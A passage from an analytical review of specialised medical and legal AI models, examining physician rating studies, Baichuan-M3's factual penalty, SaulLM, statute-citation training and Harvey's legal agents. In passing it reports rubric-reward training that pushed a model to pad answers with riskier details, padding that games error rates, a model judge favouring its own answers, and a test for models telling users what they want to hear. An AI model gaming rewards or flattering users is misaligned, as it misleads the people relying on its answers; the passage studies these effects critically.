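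Individual ratings were noisy. Agreement between physicians rating the same answer was only 0.10 to 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their ratings were within one point of each other 89 to 95% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a four-point scale when every system averages above 3. Averaging over 300 ratings per system removes much of this noise, but not the effect of a preference that all the physicians share, such as for well-organised prose.

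### The reviewers and the companies

The first version that the journal's reviewers saw had no physician ratings. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had written HealthBench, that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only grader, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest. The reviewer also noted that both public benchmarks might have been in the general models' training data. The researchers had typed questions into the clinical products by hand through a browser but queried the general models through their programming interfaces, which might affect the length and formatting of answers and the hidden instructions.

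Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 private queries and replacing GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three models from different companies. They also dropped their statistical comparison of "clinical" and "general" systems as groups, which rested on two products and three models. The browser problem remained because the products had no public programming interface. In the second round, the reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues declined, arguing that clinicians experience verbosity and layout as part of the product. That choice is reasonable for someone buying a product, but matched answers would have shown how much of the gap was due to presentation rather than accuracy.

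Between the preprint and the published paper, which used different graders, OpenEvidence's HealthBench score fell from 74.3 to 62.6 and UpToDate's from 75.2 to 61.3, apparently on the same answers. OpenEvidence's gap to the top GPT model changed little, from 22.7 points to 25.4. The general models led both products under either grading method, but a HealthBench score means little unless the method is known. The reviewer wanted the physicians' ratings treated as the main evidence, and Vishwanath and colleagues agreed.

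Another reviewer noted that on NOHARM, a benchmark for the safety of medical recommendations, a specialised model had very narrowly beaten the best general one. The revised paper drops the claim that the distinction between clinical and general models may become artificial, and limits its conclusion to particular tasks.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology, alleging "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest. OpenEvidence said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal required. The preprint lists consulting for Google, the maker of Gemini, among his interests. UpToDate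 objected that the sample was small and can't be reproduced by others, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard.

UpToDate's last point matters most here. The physicians gave their professional impression of each answer, and no one checked every claim against a fixed standard. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that holistic ratings favour the leading general models because they are more fluent and conversational. She still found the real-query comparison one of the most compelling parts of the work. Good prose may therefore have raised the general models' ratings, so specialised products are not the only ones that can benefit from it.

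### Physicians who preferred the specialist

Shortly afterwards a larger study came out the other way. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June. They compared its answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search switched on. The 149 physicians who rated them each saw two unlabelled answers to a question in their own specialty and said which was better on five axes. The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. These are the results for accuracy:

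| System | All comparisons | Its answer was longer | Its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

Every system looked more accurate when its answer was the longer of the two. Longer answers may contain more correct detail, but the comparisons were about factual accuracy, and a short answer can be entirely accurate. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which probably partly explains why it came last. Length can't fully explain OpenEvidence's lead, since OpenEvidence won even when its answer was shorter.

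In the main analysis, the physicians judged OpenEvidence's source material more authoritative by 38.8 points, its widest margin on any axis, even though they saw only text with the citations removed. An answer can name a guideline in its prose, which would give them some evidence about its sources, but they were largely judging how well sourced the answer sounded.

When a separate, randomly chosen group of physicians saw the same prose with its citations, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy rose from 24.7 to 35.7 points. Perhaps some raters used the citations to check claims, although the median comparison took only 127 seconds. The citations may also have helped them recognise the product, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the increase could be partly due to chance.

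OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, and they fixed the statistical plan in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 1.2% completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity doesn't explain most of the lead.

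The two studies differ in ways that could explain their disagreement. In each, the questions came from people using the winning side's tool. NYU clinicians had typed theirs into a version of GPT, while Feng and colleagues used questions from OpenEvidence users. Doctors may well ask different tools different questions. NYU's raters scored answers one at a time and were not necessarily specialists in the question's field, while Feng and colleagues matched raters to questions by specialty and showed them answers in pairs. The studies also tested different versions of the systems, and the OpenEvidence versions were several months apart.

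Different questions can't fully explain why the results differ, though. Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison on 187 HealthBench questions, and physicians again rated OpenEvidence the most accurate, by 14.1 points. On HealthBench questions graded by AI models with rubrics, OpenEvidence had scored 25 points below GPT-5.2. The grading method probably matters a great deal. When Feng and colleagues had three general models judge the same pairs as the physicians, the models usually agreed on the winner but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians' (−0.2).

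Neither study supports the conclusion that specialist products make either more or fewer factual errors. They show that practising physicians' judgments of accuracy vary with the questions, the length of the answers and possibly the citations. Because the products' training is secret, even a decisive result in either direction would not have shown the effect of fine-tuning.

### Training with a penalty for false claims

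Developers can train a model against making false claims. The Chinese company Baichuan did this with a medical model of 235 billion parameters, which Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Baichuan-M3*. Baichuan had trained its previous model mainly with rubric rewards. Once that model met the common criteria, training pushed it to earn the remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which raised the risk of hallucination.

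The new training keeps the rubric and adds a fact checker:

1. A small model splits each answer into atomic claims, meaning single statements that someone could verify without the rest of the text.
2. A search agent looks for evidence in authoritative medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.
3. The system groups claims that mean the same thing and calculates a weighted share of refuted and uncertain ones. This share, with a minus sign, is the factual penalty.
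4. The penalty joins the rubric score in the reward for reinforcement learning.

The grouping is there because a plain error percentage is easy to game. An answer with 2 false claims out of 20 has an error rate of 10%. If the model adds 20 true but useless statements, the rate falls to 5% and both errors are still there. A strict penalty also has the opposite danger, that the model learns to say very little. Dou and colleagues therefore switch the penalty on gradually, according to how well the answer does on the rubric:

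$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}}-0.85}{0.20}\right)$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the rubric score between 0 and 1, $R_{\text{fact}}$ is the factual penalty between −1 and 0, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. An answer with a rubric score of 0.80 receives about 8% of the penalty, and one with 0.90 receives about 92%. The model first learns to give a complete answer and then to remove false claims. The drawback is that false claims in poor answers are barely penalized.

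There is also some reason to doubt the weights in step 3. Dou and colleagues intend errors in core diagnostic statements to count more than errors in marginal ones, but the formula measures how closely a claim resembles a sentence in the answer, not how much harm it could do. To save time, the system also reuses earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings, and they acknowledge that it may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. For the final evaluation, they used live searches instead of stored verdicts and extracted the claims with GPT-5.

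| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims (%) | Uncertain claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 (previous model) | 60.1 | 5.73 | 5.43 |
| Baichuan-M3 without the penalty | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 63.3 | 2.37 | 2.78 |

The penalty cut refuted claims by almost half and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. An answer with 50 claims would contain 1.2 refuted claims on average instead of 2.3. This is the clearest evidence in this section that changing a medical model's training can reduce false statements in free text.

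This comparison doesn't show that medical training as a whole reduced refuted claims. Dou and colleagues compare the finished model with a version that lacks only the penalty, and they give no refuted-claim rate for the underlying general model. The general model GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer refuted claims than Baichuan-M3. Baichuan reports the lowest overall hallucination rate for its own model, 3.5%, because that figure also counts half of the uncertain claims; the same calculation gives about 3.8% for GPT-5.2. The evaluation also uses a stronger version of the checker that supplied the training signal, so the results would leave out any type of error that the checker tends to miss.

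In a second experiment, Dou and colleagues trained a copy of an earlier version of the model with the rubric reward alone. It reached the highest HealthBench score of the three methods they compared, about 0.68, but its hallucination rate rose to about 8%. A constant penalty lowered the rate but badly damaged the HealthBench score. The gradual penalty lowered the rate to about 3.5% and kept the score near 0.665. A medical model can therefore improve on HealthBench while making more false claims, so KMed's large gains there do not necessarily mean a lower error rate.

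To find out why false claims became rarer, Dou and colleagues probed whether each claim matched the knowledge stored in the model. Among the refuted claims that remained after training with the penalty, the share that matched rose to 44.9%. In those cases, the model had stored a false fact and reproduced it. Dou and colleagues call the remaining errors predominantly honest, but 44.9% is less than half. They conclude more broadly, and more plausibly, that the penalty added little knowledge and mainly stopped the model from making claims that its stored knowledge didn't support.

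## Open legal models on exams, legal tasks and statute citation

Law offers a check on free text that medicine mostly lacks, because a quoted statute either has the stated number and wording or it doesn't. Besides commercial legal models such as Harvey's, there are open ones whose developers have published their training methods in detail. The largest are SaulLM-54B and SaulLM-141B, named for their billions of parameters. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024), in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, built them from Mixtral, a pair of general models of the same sizes, in three stages:

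1. Continued pretraining on more than 500 billion tokens of English-language legal text, such as court opinions, legislation and legal web pages. They mixed in some mathematics, general text and instructions to preserve the models' other skills.
2. SFT on about a million general instructions, plus legal dialogues that Mixtral itself had written.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward model. For the legal questions, Mixtral chose the preferred answers by factual accuracy, relevance and coherence.

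Colombo and colleagues do not describe any check by lawyers in the third stage, so its judgments of accuracy could only be as good as Mixtral's knowledge of the law.

### SaulLM's gains and their cost

The models were tested on LegalBench-Instruct, whose tasks include spotting legal issues, recalling rules and interpreting texts. The score is balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't do well by always giving the most common one.

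| Model | Mean balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-54B | 63.59 |
| SaulLM-54B | 73.32 |
| Mixtral-141B | 67.35 |
| SaulLM-141B | 75.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.20 |
| GPT-4 (May 2024) | 73.35 |

Both legal models beat their general counterparts by 8 to 10 points. The larger one also beat GPT-4, and the smaller one tied with it. But the Mixtral versions in the table had gone through Mistral's undisclosed instruction training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of legal text from the effect of different instruction training.

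Colombo and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they gave Mixtral-54B the same instruction and preference training as SaulLM but skipped the continued pretraining. It scored about 65%, against 73% for SaulLM. This is better evidence for continued pretraining than anything from the medical models trained on PubMed papers. Some of the eight-point difference may still come from practice at answering, because the pretraining mix included large collections of instructions, some of them legal.

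The preference stage raised SaulLM-54B's average from about 66% to 73%, but it lowered the score on 62.5% of the tasks that require a legal conclusion. It also made the model wordier, and on some interpretation tasks the scoring program could no longer find the model's answer.

Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that both SaulLM models are slightly weaker than Mixtral and Llama 3 at following general instructions. Legal training doesn't always damage other abilities, though. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored about the same on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, before and after training on German law (71.6 and 71.0). MMLU doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions, so the two findings are compatible.

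### More legal knowledge or more abstention

LegalBench-Instruct doesn't measure false statements. The best evidence on those comes from comparing SaulLM-7B, an earlier model in the same family, with its base, Mistral-7B. In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) asked both models 8,920 questions about simple legal facts, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a case. The prompt contained five solved examples, and in one condition it also told the model to reply "I don't know" if it couldn't answer correctly. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy and abstention rates they report.

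| Model and prompt | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, told to abstain if unsure | 59.4 | 34.8 | 5.8 |
| SaulLM-7B, told to abstain if unsure | 48.9 | 11.3 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B, no such instruction | 59.5 | 39.7 | 0.8 |
| SaulLM-7B, no such instruction | 62.9 | 37.1 | 0.0 |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that training on legal documents substantially improves factuality, citing a rise in precision (the share of attempted answers that are right) from 63% to 81%. But when both models answered nearly everything, SaulLM got only about 3 points more right, so most of the rise in precision comes from abstaining.

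However, SaulLM tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. Assuming it would have given the same answers under both prompts, it would have been right on only about 35% of the questions it declined, compared with 81% of those it attempted. Its error rate was a third of Mistral's. Under the scoring rule that subtracts λ points for each wrong answer, SaulLM scores higher than Mistral when λ is above about 0.45. But without the solved examples, it declined 85.6% of the questions and was right on only 68% of the rest.

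### SaulLM against other general models

In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) tested SaulLM-54B on a different task, labelling sentences from Texas criminal appeals as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. Always answering "fact" would have scored 62%. With instructions alone, SaulLM got 67.4% right, and Llama 3 8B, a general model about a seventh of its size, got 65.4%. When the prompt also asked for a justification, Llama got 75.9% and SaulLM 72.8%. Neither gap means much, because they amount to 13 and 20 of the 647 test sentences, and a different prompt layout alone raised Llama's instructions-only score to 67.2%.

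SaulLM handled solved examples in the prompt much better (64.8% against 45.8%). But Llama reached 85.3% after fine-tuning on 2,585 labelled sentences, in the best of 36 settings, so for this task a small set of relevant labelled examples helped more than hundreds of billions of tokens of legal text.

*LAMUS* provides little evidence on how SaulLM compares with newer general models. Qwen3-Thinking scored 56.1%, lower than SaulLM. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.41% under all three kinds of prompt, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to problems reading its output. Exactly 5.41% of the test sentences have "other" as their correct label, so the program probably recorded every reply as "other". Wang and colleagues also didn't test Mixtral, so SaulLM can't be compared with its base model.

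Chinese benchmarks show more clearly how legal models fall behind as newer models come out. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports average scores of 0.37 for Wisdom-Interrogatory and 0.45 for DISC-LawLLM, two older legal models, and 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro. *LegalOne* (2026) leaves existing legal models out of its comparison because they lag so far behind. Legal training can still help when the base model is current. LegalOne's smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, performs about as well as the general Qwen3-8B. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a model built for labour law averages 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the best general model and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model.

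### How much law is in a better bar exam score?

In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on practice questions for the Multistate Bar Exam, the multiple-choice part of the US licensing exam for lawyers. Each model had to name the area of law, write an explanation and choose a letter from A to D. Only the letter was scored, and a reply without a readable letter was marked wrong. They tested 24 combinations of prompt and answer format on 200 questions.

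Llama 3's median accuracy rose from 45% to 54% after training on 20 questions from each of seven areas of law, or up to 140 in all. Mean accuracy rose more, from 35.8% to 52.5%, and the share of unreadable replies fell from 30.5% to 1.6%. The paper's text gives the starting median as 48%, but in its results table that is the median after training on one question per area.

Counting only the readable replies removes almost the whole gain:

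$$\frac{35.8}{100-30.5} \approx 51.5\% \qquad\text{before},\qquad \frac{52.5}{100-1.6} \approx 53.4\% \qquad\text{after}$$

So about 2 of the 17 points might be legal knowledge, and the rest looks like the format effect that lowered some medical models' exam scores so much. The estimate is rough because the questions with unreadable replies may have been easier or harder than the rest. The same calculation for Llama 2, trained on the full set, gives a rise from about 32% to 39%, which could reflect more real learning.

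A good prompt achieved nearly as much as training. The best untrained combination, which included one solved example in the prompt, scored 56.9%. The best trained one scored 59.0%, or about four more questions correct. Training on all 1,514 questions gave 55.7% at best, and training on 140 is unlikely to have taught the model much law. The average human score is 67.5%.

To train models on the form of a lawyer's answer, Fernandes and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rewrite the informal explanations in the practice material as issue, rule, application and conclusion, the standard structure for bar exam answers. They didn't verify the rewritten versions, and in one published example Llama added a constitutional doctrine that the original hadn't mentioned. They also didn't check whether the trained models' own explanations were true, so there is no evidence that the law in these well-structured arguments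 is more reliable than before.

### Checking quoted statutes

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, trained models specifically to make fewer false legal claims. Their benchmark, LegalHalBench, has 1,988 questions on Chinese civil and criminal law. They count five kinds of hallucination: a wrong law name, a wrong article number, an invented provision, a real provision that doesn't fit the question, and advice that contradicts the law. Three measures cover these:

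- The non-hallucinated statute rate is the share of quoted statutes whose name, number and text are all correct. A program finds the most similar real statute and compares the two. As the rule is written, the answer must contain the statute's actual text, so even a faithful paraphrase fails.
- Statute relevance runs from 0 to 10. If the quoted statute is correct, a judging model rates how well it answers the question. If it contains errors, the judge rates how well its content agrees with a reference statute, so the right rule under the wrong number can still score well.
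- Legal claim truthfulness, also from 0 to 10, is GPT-4-turbo's rating of how well the advice agrees with the reference statute. Advice that the statute neither supports nor contradicts gets 6.

Three lawyers reviewed 100 answers for each measure. Results on the first measure matched their judgments 98% of the time. The rank correlation with their scores was 0.82 for relevance and 0.62 for truthfulness, so truthfulness, the measure closest to the user's main concern, is the least reliable.

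Hu and colleagues began with SFT on about 16,000 questions. GPT-4-turbo wrote the answers, with real statutes either supplied in advance or substituted for the ones it had produced. They followed this with three rounds of a method they call HIPO. In each round, the model answers the training questions, and a program drops those where the statutes are correct and the answer is close enough in meaning to the reference. For the remaining questions, the reference is the preferred answer $y_w$ and the model's own attempt is the rejected answer $y_l$:

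$$\mathcal{L} = h(y_l)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(y_w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l)$$

The first term is the next-token loss on the reference answer, weighted by h, which depends on the statute errors in the model's own attempt. This term pushes the model to recite the correct provision. The second term is ordinary DPO, which only trains the model to make the reference answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

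| Model | Statutes fully correct (%) | Relevance (0–10) | Truthfulness (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B (base) | 6.5 | 5.12 | 8.52 |
| GLM4 with SFT | 26.9 | 5.83 | 8.77 |
| GLM4 with SFT and DPO | 28.7 | 6.90 | 9.04 |
| GLM4 with SFT and HIPO | 38.4 | 7.03 | 9.08 |
| Qwen2 7B (base) | 7.5 | 5.63 | 8.57 |
| Qwen2 with SFT | 24.2 | 5.18 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2 with SFT and HIPO | 27.4 | 5.93 | 9.18 |
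| Wisdom-Interrogatory | 18.1 | 5.44 | 8.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | 6.42 | 8.88 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | 6.95 | 9.30 |

For GLM4, Hu and colleagues report relative improvements of 37.13% in statute relevance and 6.56% in truthfulness. Relevance rose by 1.90 points from 5.12, and truthfulness by 0.56 from 8.52. As a share of the distance to a perfect 10, the two gains are almost equal, at 39% and 38%. The reported percentages make the model look much better at finding a fitting statute and only slightly better at giving true advice, but a score of 8.52 out of 10 can't rise by 37%.

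Other rows show more clearly that citing statutes correctly and giving good advice are different skills. Supervised fine-tuning tripled Qwen2's rate of correct statutes, but relevance fell and truthfulness barely changed. The model had learned to recite real provisions, but often ones that didn't help the person asking. GPT-4o mini almost never reproduced a statute exactly, yet its advice scored higher for truthfulness than advice from the older legal model Wisdom-Interrogatory, which got 18% of its statutes right.

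A user could easily take an exact quotation as a sign of sound advice. Hu and colleagues tested helpfulness separately by having GPT-4-turbo compare pairs of answers. They told it to credit legal provisions for relevance, whether or not the provisions were real, and to give more credit for a relevant provision than for none, so even an invented quotation could win points. The HIPO version of GLM4 won or drew more than 75% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had the higher truthfulness score.

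### What the training rewarded

HIPO beat ordinary DPO by almost 10 points on exact statutes, but by only 0.13 on relevance and 0.04 on truthfulness. That fits its design, because its checks cover the wording of statutes and the answer's similarity to a reference but don't test the advice separately. SFT doubled GLM4's score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference wording, from 0.150 to 0.304, while truthfulness rose by 3%. In the bar exam study, the models quickly learned to produce a readable answer letter. SaulLM's broader training improved its performance on a broad set of legal tasks.

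A developer who wants more accurate legal advice therefore probably needs to check the advice itself during training, as Baichuan did with medical claims. Training may not be the best way to get exact citations. Even after HIPO, 62% of the statutes GLM4 quoted failed the check, and a legal database could supply the text word for word. Hu and colleagues compared their models with retrieval only on similarity to the reference answers, so they don't show which approach produces fewer false citations.

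## Harvey's legal models from 2024 to 2026

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, has tried two ways of specialising models. In 2024 it worked with OpenAI to train a version of GPT-4 on case law. In 2025 it opened its product to general models from other companies, and in 2026 it went back to training, this time on legal assignments instead of legal text. Outsiders have tested the academic legal models, but almost every figure for Harvey's models comes from the company or from partners that helped build them.

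### The case law model

Harvey first tried ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval, but found both too limited for case law research, in which lawyers look for precedents to support an argument. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the two companies then trained a custom GPT-4, starting with Delaware cases and expanding to all US case law. They added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of the legal text used for SaulLM.

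To test the custom model, Harvey showed lawyers from ten of the largest law firms the model's answers next to GPT-4's for the same questions. The lawyers preferred the custom model's answers 97% of the time. Winston Weinberg, one of Harvey's founders, said this was usually because it gave a "longer, more complete answer" that dealt with the nuances of the question and covered more relevant cases.

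That explanation makes the 97% hard to interpret. The extra cases make the longer answer look better researched, but it is better legal work only if they exist and support the argument. A lawyer would have to look up each case to check, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the lawyers did so, how many questions they saw, or whether they knew which model had written which answer. The advantage of longer answers in the OpenEvidence study was too small to produce a 97% preference by itself, so the lawyers probably liked the content too, though it could still have been wrong.

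Harvey's founders had already relied on lawyers' approval in an early trial. They had GPT-3 answer 100 landlord and tenant questions from Reddit, and lawyers said they would have sent 86 of the answers to a client unedited. GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards, so its high approval rate is a reason not to treat approval as a measure of accuracy.

OpenAI also reports an 83% increase in "factual responses", which sounds closer to a measurement of accuracy. But it doesn't define a factual response or give GPT-4's starting rate. If the figure is a relative increase in the share of answers that are factual, then

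$$f_{\text{custom}} = 1.83\,f_{\text{GPT-4}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f_{\text{GPT-4}} \le \frac{1}{1.83} \approx 55\%$$

An 83% increase could be a rise from 50% to 91.5% of answers being factual, or a rise from 10% to 18.3%, which would leave more than four in five answers not factual. If Harvey instead counted factual statements, longer answers could raise the count without lowering the error rate.

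Weinberg also said that the model doesn't make up cases and that the cases it cites support every sentence it writes. Harvey hasn't published the check behind this claim, so it isn't strong evidence. OpenAI doesn't say whether either model could search for cases during the test, so any reduction in errors might not come entirely from the changed weights.

### General models catch up

In May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that it would add models from Anthropic and Google to its product. It reported that seven models, three of them not from OpenAI, now outperformed the "originally benchmarked Harvey system" on BigLaw Bench, less than a year after the first results. BigLaw Bench is Harvey's own set of legal tasks, with criteria written by experts.

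Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* goes further than Harvey's announcement when it describes general models as beating Harvey's fine-tuned legal model and forcing the company to scrap it. In the announcement, Harvey never identifies the original system as the case law model, and it tested the seven newer models inside its own systems, after optimising them for that use. BigLaw Bench also covers work such as drafting and trial preparation, whereas the case law model was built for research.

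The result shows that general progress overtook Harvey's 2024 system within a year, which would matter to a law firm choosing a product. It doesn't show that the training failed, even if the original system did use the case law model. Showing that would require a comparison with GPT-4, the model's base, and the seven models were mostly or entirely newer.

The general models kept improving on BigLaw Bench, from about 60% in the GPT-4o generation to 90% in the GPT-5 generation, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had reached 91.7% by April 2026, only slightly above GPT-5.4's 91.0%.

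At least some of the earlier rise seems to come from better legal knowledge. In one task, models must list statements that US evidence law doesn't count as hearsay and, separately, hearsay that a court can admit anyway. Early models mixed up the lists or swapped them entirely. Most models now get them right, especially with web search.

Harvey wrote in its 2025 announcement that as models converge on the right answer, tone, style and structure increasingly determine which answer experts prefer. Preference tests therefore become less informative about accuracy as models improve. Style didn't necessarily decide the 2024 comparison, though, when GPT-4 may have been wrong much more often.

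Harvey has also used BigLaw Bench to check whether models tell users what they want to hear. It chose questions on which experts agreed, such as whether an action would trigger a clause entitling an investor to the same terms as others. It then asked each question neutrally, as a fund manager hoping to avoid the clause, and as an investor hoping to benefit from it. The law is the same in all three versions, so a model that changes its answer to suit the user is making an error. A single preference rating could easily miss it. Harvey says the test identified models prone to this error, but it gives no scores.

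### Training on legal assignments

The 2026 models come from a different method, reinforcement learning against rubrics written by legal experts. Harvey built it around the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, introduced on May 6. LAB has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law and more than 75,000 grading criteria. In training, each task works roughly like this:

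1. The model receives a short request, written as if from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant.
2. It searches and reads the documents, then saves a finished piece of work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract.
3. A second model checks the work against the rubric and marks each criterion as passed or failed.
4. The share of criteria passed becomes the main part of the reward.

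One task concerns the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The model has to find the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, rate the risk of each and recommend what to do. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. One criterion is whether the model's report states that a licence would stop being exclusive after the sale, and another is whether it gives the total financial exposure.

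LAB's main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the economics of the deal. The rubric pass rate, the share of individual criteria met, is much higher.

Harvey's first experiments suggested that this training mainly changes how a model goes about a task. In its *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research*, a small general model, Qwen3.5-9B, met 63.0% of criteria after only 40 training steps, up from 42.5%. It made 67% fewer keyword searches and read over 20% more text. The strongest general models already worked this way, opening most of the documents and reading them in full. A model that reads the whole contract will make fewer mistakes about it, even if it knows no more law.

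### What GLM-5.1 learned

The most informative account of the method is for GLM-5.1, an open general model that Harvey trained with the company Applied Compute. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that the rubric pass rate rose from 0.853 to 0.913 and the all-pass rate from 0.059 to 0.126. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) adds that the test used 180 tasks kept out of training, with about 10,000 criteria. The model therefore met every criterion on about 23 tasks after training, up from about 11.

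A model that meets 91% of the criteria can still fail most tasks because each task has about 56 of them. If every criterion had an independent 0.913 chance of passing, the chance of passing them all would be

$$0.913^{56} \approx 0.6\%$$

The actual rate is far higher, at 12.6%, because failures cluster in particular tasks, but about 157 of the 180 tasks still have at least one failure.

This was a proper matched pair because both versions ran in the same harness, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions and summarises its earlier work when it runs out of room for more text. A better harness can raise scores without any training. In the Baseten experiments, a harness that summarised earlier reading multiplied the all-pass rate by 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 3.7 for GPT-5.5. Nguyen and Reilly also conclude, in *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, that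 harness design matters more than the training method for a small legal model. Before training, GLM-5.1 scored about the same in the old and new harnesses, so the later gain required the change in its weights.

Harvey and Applied Compute counted the criteria that went from failing to passing because of three changes in behaviour:

- Exactness accounts for 243. The untrained model made calculation errors and rounded figures partway through, for example from 1.9 to 2.
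- Completeness accounts for 185. The trained model learned to always produce the file it had been asked for.
- Grounding accounts for 70. The untrained model sometimes invented items in the source documents or brought in findings from elsewhere.

The exactness gains are the best evidence of better accuracy. Precise figures can also make a model sound expert, but a wrong figure earns no credit under a rubric that specifies the right one. Gains in completeness are weaker evidence. On one acquisition memo, the untrained model met only 6.1% of the criteria because its script crashed and it looked for its output in the wrong place. The trained model met 80.3%. This is a big practical improvement, but it doesn't show that the trained model makes fewer false statements, because the untrained model delivered no memo to compare.

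The grounding criteria are the most relevant to hallucination, but they are the smallest group, about 14% of the 498 criteria. Invention still became less common, which is encouraging because the training didn't explicitly penalize it. When Baichuan trained a medical model with a rubric reward alone, hallucinations increased. The difference may be that legal rubrics require facts from a fixed set of documents, so an invented finding can't satisfy them. But the rubrics cover only what their writers expected to see, so a memo can meet a criterion and also contain a false claim that no criterion mentions. Neither company reports how many invented claims the two versions made.

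### Tenet

Harvey announced its next model, Tenet, on August 20, according to Legaltech News' *Harvey Introduces Tenet, Its First Post-Trained AI Model for Legal* (2026). Harvey and Fireworks AI made Tenet from Kimi K3, another open general model, using about 1,750 training tasks built like those in LAB. According to Harvey, the reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of underlying legal issues solved and a bonus for a perfect score. It also included a small preference for shorter work, so Tenet couldn't gain simply by writing more, as Harvey's 2024 model might have done with the lawyers.

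The scores below come from Harvey's announcement and Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work*.

| Test | Kimi K3 (%) | Tenet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, all criteria met | 10.8 | 19.7 |
| LAB Contracts, all criteria met | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8 | 74.0 |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3 | 55.5 |
| PRBench, hard questions | 36.0 | 36.8 |

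The first four tests involve long assignments with documents and tools. The gains there are probably real, but some are smaller than they look. LAB Contracts has only 50 test tasks, so a two-point difference is one task. On APEX Agents, Kimi K3's 58.8% comes from the benchmark's publisher, Mercor, while Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness. Harvey discloses that Kimi K3 scores 67.5% in that harness without Harvey's training. The difference in setup accounts for 8.7 points of Tenet's 15.2-point lead, and training accounts for at most 6.5.

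The LAB comparison has a milder version of the same problem. Kimi K3's score comes from the testing company Vals AI, while Harvey did its own testing of Tenet, with one extra tool for ending a task. The gain is about 11 of the 120 test tasks, just under two standard errors if the two runs are treated as separate samples. A paired test on the same tasks might be more decisive.

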